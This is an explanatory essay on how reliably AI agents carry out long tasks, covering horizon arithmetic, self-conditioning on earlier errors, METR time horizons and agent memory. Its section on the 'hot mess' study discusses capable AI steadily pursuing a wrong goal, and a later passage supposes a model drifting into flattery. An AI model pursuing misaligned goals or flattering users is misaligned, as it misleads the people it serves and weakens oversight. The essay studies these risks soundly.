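A programming agent can keep the same manner and preferences all week and still choose one date format on Monday and write code for another on Wednesday. A single error among the hundreds of steps in between is enough to cause this. Such errors are more likely when each step is less reliable, and how much they matter depends on what the agent does next.

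### How errors add up

Horizon length is the longest task that a model completes at a stated success rate, counted in steps or in the time a person would need. For steps, there is a simple formula. Suppose each step goes right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to the success rate s that we want gives

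p^H = s

H × ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

With 99% accuracy per step and a success rate of 50%, H is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, H is 693 steps. The table gives the horizon for three success rates.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

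When a model is highly accurate at each step, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes that number ten times larger, but adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of short questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests therefore make progress seem to slow down when the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

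The argument is right, but the error rate still has to fall tenfold, which may take a lot of compute. By the earlier estimates, a thousand times the training compute cuts the reducible error by 29% or 70%, depending on the exponent. If errors per step fell in the same proportion, the horizon would grow only 1.4-fold or 3.3-fold, so compounding would not make up for a weak scaling exponent. Nobody has shown that step errors follow the loss this closely, though, and post-training can reduce them separately.

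The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real models often become less accurate as a task goes on, which makes the true horizon shorter than the formula predicts from their accuracy on the first few steps. They can also find and fix some of their own errors, which makes it longer. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. A scaffold that reruns the tests after every edit might achieve this without changing the model's parameters.

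### A task with nothing to plan

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, so they supplied the plan and the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

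They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would do about as badly.

Larger models stayed accurate for clearly longer. Greater knowledge can't explain this, since the models were given the dictionary and nearly all of them could do a single step. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per model family, so they didn't fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the gains were shrinking. One possible explanation for the gains is that a large network contains several circuits for the same job, whose errors average out. The team imitated this by having a smaller model answer many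 times on each turn and taking the most common answer. This helped only slightly, so voting is a poor substitute for a larger model.

The models struggled to keep a running total up to date while doing something else. They were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They did somewhat worse at adding given numbers to a running total, and much worse when they also had to look up the numbers.

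### Copying earlier mistakes

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on. One possible cause is length, since models often do worse as the context window fills up. Another is the errors in the context, since a model that reads its own wrong answers may produce more of them.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

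Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers in the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. One would expect this from training on text prediction, because a page of bad arithmetic is most likely to continue with more bad arithmetic.

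Greater size largely prevented the loss of accuracy over long tasks, but not the loss caused by earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but less accurate when it contained errors. The team compares this to persona drift, with the model drifting towards a character that gets sums wrong.

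Self-conditioning affects a task only after the first mistake, because until then the agent has no mistakes to copy. It therefore cannot shorten a horizon that ends at the first mistake, but it can make a job that could still be saved harder to save. For example, a stray date format takes a minute to correct on Wednesday morning, but if the agent takes it as the project's convention, it may have repeated it forty times by Friday.

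The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whereas pretraining rewards likely continuations. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model approaches each new turn more independently.

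Some simpler remedies did not work as well. Gemma 3 models that wrote out a chain of thought still got worse as the errors in their history increased. Telling models to recheck their previous total used up the context window, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but this task needs only the latest total from the past. A programming agent whose older turns were deleted would lose Monday's decision about dates.

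There is rougher evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory exercise. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's notes on failed agent runs for cases in which earlier errors had led to later ones. They put the share of such cases at about 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These figures are loose estimates because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

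### How far reasoning extended a task in 2025

The same team then gave models all the words in one turn and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
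| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from the horizon formula. It includes only errors the model left uncorrected, since a model can correct itself while it reasons. All four models are more than a year old, so the table shows what reasoning did for that generation and is not a guide to current models.

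A network with a fixed number of layers can in principle add a whole list in parallel, so proofs about serial computation do not explain the failure at six words. These models had apparently not learned to do this. The team then replaced the numbers with small matrices to be multiplied in order, a problem that does seem to need more layers as it grows. Direct answers failed with just two matrices.

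The hybrid Qwen3-Next beat larger models that use attention alone. This hints that architecture also matters, but the models also differ in their training, which could explain the result.

### Consistent errors and random ones

The horizon formula does not distinguish between an agent that always mixes up dates in the same way and one that does so only on some runs, although the two need different remedies.

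Take the two ferries that meet after three hours, and suppose a model answers the question many times. Statisticians split its average squared error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Three imaginary models show how it works.

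| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 hours | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 hour half the time, 5 hours the other half | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 hours half the time, 6 hours the other half | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* because it matters for safety. If a highly capable system steadily pursued the wrong goal, its errors would show up as bias, but if it failed in a different way each time, they would show up as variance and look more like industrial accidents.

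They usually ran each question at least 30 times, on models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The questions came from two multiple-choice exams, a set about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. For multiple-choice answers they used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

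Across all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This might only be because hard questions need more reasoning and produce more scattered mistakes. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more random.

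The team grouped MMLU exam questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy.

In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. On average the larger models headed for the lowest point, but their individual runs still scattered around it.

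### What the trend with size can show

Part of the opposite movement on easy and hard questions may be arithmetic. Consider one unit test that a model passes with probability p, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. Dividing the variance by the total gives

error-incoherence = p

For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model whose pass rate on a hard test improves from 10% to 60% therefore becomes six times as incoherent by this measure.

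On an easy set, the same arithmetic can lower error-incoherence. In a set of 100 questions, five might have a wrong answer key, so that correct answers to them are always marked wrong. A small model that gets each of the other 95 right 80% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 63%. For a larger model that gets them right 99% of the time, the figure would be 16%, because most of its remaining error comes from being marked wrong every time on the five bad questions.

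The measure that Hägele and colleagues used for exams is more complicated, since wrong answers can be spread over several options. But an ordinary gain in accuracy could produce both of their trends, even if the way the models pursue a goal did not change. The comparison of long and short attempts is stronger evidence, because accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

It is also debatable how well the measure detects goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a steady aim, even though his behavior is unpredictable. A model that subtracts the ferries' speeds on every attempt is perfectly consistent, but no one would say it is pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues grant that their method needs a known right answer, which makes it hard to apply to hidden or open-ended goals. They also worry that if developers reward the wrong behavior in training, consistent error would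 dominate as models become more capable. Their forecast that advanced systems will mostly fail without any stable goal therefore depends on training rewards being roughly right. Their size comparison also included no models larger than 32 billion parameters.

### How reasoning can extend tasks and leave more random errors

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning makes models reliable over far more steps, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random the longer a model reasons. Both can be true, because error-incoherence measures the random share of the error, not the total amount.

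Suppose a model's error is 40 units, made up of 30 of squared bias and 10 of variance, and reasoning reduces the squared bias to 2 and the variance to 3. Total error falls to an eighth of its original level, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 60%. Reasoning is well suited to removing a repeatable mistake, such as subtracting speeds that should be added, because the model can notice it on any attempt. The remaining errors depend more on chance, such as a slip deep in the chain of reasoning that occurs on one attempt but not the next.

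Letting a model reason for longer is also different from observing an attempt that happened to run long. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, performance improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may often run unusually long because the model has already gone wrong and is trying to recover.

Random errors are in one respect easier to handle, because averaging several attempts reduces them. Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. For the third ferry model, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 1 to 0.1 and leave the squared bias at 4.

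An exam allows this, but an agent that has deleted a folder or sent an email cannot average that action with nine others. Long tasks in the world require correcting mistakes along the way, before they become permanent.

### Counting in hours

Real jobs do not divide into equal steps, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures them by how long they take a skilled person. METR first times specialists in software, machine learning and computer security as they complete the tasks. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve for how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

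The result measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it, which is usually much less time than a person would need. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task. The steps have to depend on one another, as they do when each repair to a complicated program exposes a new fault.

METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revision of early 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In January 2026 Cotra had expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

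By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year.

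If a model fails at a constant rate per hour, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

In METR's own data, failures are not spread evenly in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where running it again would have helped. By the pass-or-fail calculation above, variance could account for at most 17% of its error on these tasks, so most of its failures near the limit of its ability were repeatable.

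ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed an earlier version of the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

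Increasing the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Steady exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours, can hide periods of faster and slower progress.

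METR's original tasks were self-contained, came with full instructions, and had answers that a program could check. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knows the project may finish it much sooner. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

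The November update included more tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may have little to do with coherence, because a model that carries out every step accurately will still produce a bad test if the idea behind it is poor.

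### Work that was not designed as a test

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

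Agents can now deliver some complete professional work, contrary to arguments made in 2025, though the best one still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. The index does not separate failures of coherence from failures of skill or taste. An agent may fail a design project because the third page contradicts the first, or because all three pages are consistent but ugly.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standards Epoch applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center.

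GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Stopping at a first attempt is close to the weakness that the horizon formula assumes, because a model that does not review its work will not correct its mistakes, even if it could.

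OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in everyday use in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. The figure in March was 23%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single time horizon for "research" would hide large differences between kinds of work.

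Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He converts models' scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons at 80% success, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026. By his account, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

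Even the smaller ratios are large, but using an 80% success threshold inflates them. If 46% of three-hour tasks succeed and failures come at a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be about 50 minutes. The 12-minute figure suggests that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions or missing access. If one task in five were impossible as given, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the ones he could examine.

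He also argues that the gap is growing. By the constant-rate formula, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means OpenAI's internal horizon grew 1.9-fold in seven months, while METR's trend would give nearly fourfold growth. However, researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably give it harder ones as they come to trust it, which would hold down the success rate even if the agent were improving quickly. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out much of what makes real work difficult.

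### Dividing the credit

Outsiders cannot tell whether larger networks, better training, more inference compute or better scaffolds produced these gains in deployed systems, mainly because developers change several of them at once. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects as its Opus 5.5, but the two models may differ in all four respects, and the company does not publish their sizes. METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model before testing it, which is a fair way to find out what the model can do, but part of the rise in the time horizon may therefore come from scaffolds.

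The improvements can also depend on one another. For example, an old model in an old scaffold might complete 10% of a set of jobs. Upgrading either one alone raises this to 20%, but upgrading both raises it to 60%. Counting the model first credits it with 10 points and the scaffold with 40, while counting the scaffold first reverses the shares. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures the model's contribution independently of the scaffold. Real improvements probably interact in this way, because notes and tests are of little use to a model that cannot read them properly.

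*METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up in horizon growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. There was no sign of a slowdown in November 2026. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. If errors per step fell only as fast as reducible loss does under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that compute growth would lengthen horizons by about a third each year, but they have grown tenfold. Most of the growth must therefore come from something other than larger-scale pretraining, though this does not show which of the other changes is responsible.

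The developers know more than they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

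Controlled experiments give clearer results on simpler tasks. Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family, and also switched reasoning on and off in that family. Size and reasoning each made a large difference to how well the models kept running totals. To test a week-long programming task in the same way, a laboratory would have to run its old and new models in both the old and the new scaffold, with the same inference compute, and repeat each combination often enough to average out chance. It would still need separate training runs to distinguish the effect of model size from that of training.

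## Memory that outlasts a conversation

In the last week of a month-long project, an agent will need decisions made in the first week, but a language model does not store them just by being used.

### Why every session starts from the same point

A model's predictions depend on only two things:

next-token probabilities = f(parameters, text in the context window)

Training changes a model's parameters but ordinary use does not, so people call a deployed model's weights frozen. Suppose a client tells the laboratory's agent on Monday to write dates with the day first. If the agent opens a new session on Tuesday with none of Monday's text, its probabilities are the same as if the client had never given the instruction.

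Extra training compute produces better parameters, but they are still frozen when training ends. A model trained with a thousand times the compute would better predict what clients usually want, but its parameters would contain no record of what a particular client asked for on Monday, after training had ended. The laboratory could use its faster chips to retrain the model every night on the day's work. The model could then draw on Monday's work on Tuesday, but only because the laboratory had decided to keep training it after deployment, a practice known as continual learning.

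### Three places to keep a month's work

If the agent reads and writes half a million tokens a day, it will process ten million in twenty working days. The largest context windows in common use hold about a million tokens, or roughly two days of its work.

While text is in the window, the model has the exact wording. But as the text grows, each new token takes more computation to process, and models find information less reliably, as Olmo 3 and its hybrid version both did. When the window fills up, the scaffold usually has a model summarize the older text and then deletes the original, a process called compaction. For example, the client may have explained that its billing system rejects dates that don't put the day first, and the agent may have tried converting the dates automatically and corrupted some records. If the summary contains only "Dates: day first", the agent keeps the rule but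 loses the reason and the failed experiment, and it may try the conversion again in week three.

Repeated summaries add to the loss. If each one has a 95% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 13% chance of surviving forty. Real losses may slow down, because a detail that has survived several summaries is probably prominent enough to survive the next. Ding and colleagues found that the summaries do not undo persona drift either.

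Notes stored outside the model can last as long as anyone keeps the files. The agent might maintain a list of decisions, or the scaffold might extract facts into a database. A program typically retrieves notes by converting each one and the current request into vectors, then putting the closest matches into the context window. A request on day twenty to fix the invoice export may not mention dates, so the program may leave out the note about dates.

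*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four gates between experience and better work: the system must preserve the information, access it, use it, and benefit from it. The agent in the invoice example fails at the second gate, access. If the client changed its mind in week two and the agent kept both notes, the agent may pass the first three gates and still produce the wrong format.

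The third place is the weights. The laboratory could train the model on the project's transcripts, after which the model would need no retrieval. However, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains that fitting new data can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on, so a model trained on a narrow subject may lose general knowledge and reasoning ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One set of weights also normally serves many customers, so the laboratory would need a private copy. For a model the size of Chinchilla, that copy takes up 140 billion bytes, while a month of notes might fit in a few hundred thousand.

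### The price of changing the weights

In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured what a small model forgot when it was trained for a medical exam. They compared ordinary training of all its parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and with sparse memory finetuning, which adds a large table to the network and updates only the rows that the current examples use most. They measured forgetting by how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text and answered trivia questions.

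The sparse method raised the exam score by 2.5 percentage points and kept the scores on both checks within about one point of the original model's. The other two methods raised the exam score more, but clearly shifted the scores on both checks. The model had only half a billion parameters and was trained on one subject, so the result is weak evidence of how thirty nightly updates would affect a large model.

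*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes similar trade-offs for remedies in general, saying that each gives up some new learning or old ability, or needs extra data, computation or model parts. However, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think.

### Networks that learn as they read

Some recent designs update part of the network while it is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limited a transformer's attention to the last 8,000 tokens and had it study everything it read. After each chunk of about 1,000 tokens, it adjusts its weights:

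new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the loss on the chunk)

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This is the same kind of step as in pretraining, applied to the user's text. To save computation, the team updated only the last quarter of the layers. To limit forgetting, they gave each of those layers a second small network that never changes. They also chose the starting weights by training the model to learn well from such steps.

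With 3 billion parameters, the model predicted long books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. The better predictions came almost entirely from the learning. In a smaller version, the altered layers without learning had a loss of 2.825, compared with 2.827 for a standard transformer, and turning the learning on reduced the loss to 2.805. The improvement therefore doesn't fit well under either scale or architecture, because it came from changing when the model learns.

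The team also hid a pass key in a long text and then asked for the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by text length in tokens. The last row gives the share of the text that lies within the final 8,000 tokens.

| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Limited attention, learns as it reads | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
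| Limited attention, no learning | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Share of text still in view | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

The learning model did about as well as it would have if it could find the key only while it was still in view. Its weights had stored almost none of the older keys, even though its average loss was excellent. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a drawback of compression, and compare the model to a student who remembers the intuition from a lecture but not the lecturer's first word. On the software project, such a model might learn the style of the code but forget an account number the client mentioned once.

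*Titans* (2025), from Google researchers, adds a separate memory network that updates during use, and reports that the design handles more than 2 million tokens. Google did not release the code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own version. The memory helped, raising a ranking score on a movie recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established model scored 0.45. But when they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles, fifty passes through the text changed the scores only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made them worse. They suspect that the frozen part kept giving the memory inputs in a form that no longer suited it. Their version was tiny and read text in very short pieces, so Google's may behave differently.

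None of this automatically outlasts a conversation. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that knowledge gained by such updates disappears with the context, because nothing transfers it to the more permanent weights. It proposes a network in which some parts change with every passage and others change only slowly. *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026) proposes a separate "sleep" phase in which a model integrates new facts while limiting the damage to old ones.

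### What agents learn from their own records

To measure whether agents improve with experience, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six series of related tasks. In one, an agent answers forty questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The team ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task, and calculated

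gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The table shows the average gain, in percent, for three models and several kinds of memory.

| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
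| Notepad that the model edits | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Automatic retrieval of ten notes (Mem0) | – | 20.2 | – |
| Playbook updated after each task (ACE) | – | 8.6 | – |
| The developer's own coding agent, with compaction | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. Their results with Sonnet fit that conclusion, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, the notepad did better with Gemini, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. Keeping the full history also works only while it fits in the context window, and a month of work would not fit.

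The failures are more informative than the ranking. Agents held on to early mistakes after feedback had pointed them out. The closest match to the software project is a series of 19 reported problems in one codebase, and even the top-ranked system gained almost nothing from experience there, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. The models date from the first half of 2026, however, and this ability has changed quickly since.

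The change is clearest in a board game. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played an obscure wilderness game up to thirty times and could keep notes, but their scores stayed flat. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 now improve over ten playthroughs nearly as much as people do.

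These agents could carry specific lessons forward only in notes and summaries. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes, so further training can make a model much better at using a memory, even though it does not give the model one. But an outside audit in July found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI stopped running 18 playthroughs because the extra practice had little effect, though it made that decision before the three best learners came out.

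Keeping more text does not always improve scores. When the scaffold summarized at 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the context window was about 90% full, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher.

Preserving a model's earlier reasoning can improve its performance more than having it reason for longer. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard scaffold, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping the effort low but switching to a scaffold that preserves earlier reasoning increased the score to 98.0%, at a lower cost.

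*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with frozen weights that stored corrections and reports of which attempts had succeeded. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as it did with a fixed collection of documents, and the agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. Models also benefited from records that a different model had accumulated.

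### Is learning in the weights necessary?

The argument that a long-lived agent must keep changing its weights rests on two premises. The first is that a month of work teaches things nobody can write down, such as a feel for which parts of the code tend to break together. The second is that external storage becomes inadequate as the agent keeps running. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining several kinds of memory, warns that a system with a frozen core must either let its records grow without limit or compress them until it loses something important. It concedes that current ways of updating weights also lead to memorization and forgetting.

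*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can keep learning without continuous changes to its weights. On this view, the agent's notes need only contain enough for a capable model to reconstruct a skill when needed. People can also read, correct or delete a note, which is much harder to do with a change spread over billions of parameters.

If the first side is right, agents with frozen weights should level off after some practice, whatever notes they keep, and agents that update their weights should overtake them on long projects. If the second side is right, each new generation of frozen models should learn more from experience, and a new model given the old model's notes should keep most of what the old one had learned. The board game and the transferable records favor the second side, as does the fact that deployed models now finish tasks that take people a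 working week. The codebase series and the failure of extra playthroughs favor the first, but both involve older models.

No one has yet run the decisive comparison. Asawa and colleagues tested no methods that update weights, and their series are far shorter than a month's work. The board game's ten playthroughs would take a person 20 to 40 hours. The evidence so far suggests that notes are enough for coherence over about a week of work, but it doesn't show whether they are enough for longer periods.

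Frozen weights help preserve a model's identity by keeping its character the same. Notes preserve facts and promises better than manner. Even with a description of their assigned character in view, models displayed it less as a conversation went on. But a model with frozen weights that drifts into flattery on Monday still starts Tuesday with its usual character. If Monday's conversation had updated its weights, the flattery could carry over and reach other customers who share those weights.

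## The arguments for scale and for new architecture, premise by premise

Someone running a month-long project may see frozen weights as a problem to work around, but Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, sees them as a sign that language models are the wrong kind of system. Yet he also wrote the essay that supporters of scale quote most often.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern he saw in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that uses far more computation does better. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if they will always have the same amount.

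In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton contrasts built-in human knowledge with two general methods, search and learning, rather than scale with architecture. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a human-invented design that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

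The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where Sutton's bitter lesson stops applying, since not every problem resembles those that search and learning have solved. Sutton himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) that the lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not hold for the next 70 years.

He thinks language models both confirm the lesson and violate it. Learning from internet text let them use enormous amounts of computation, but people wrote that text, and the supply is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them.

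### Who wants to change what

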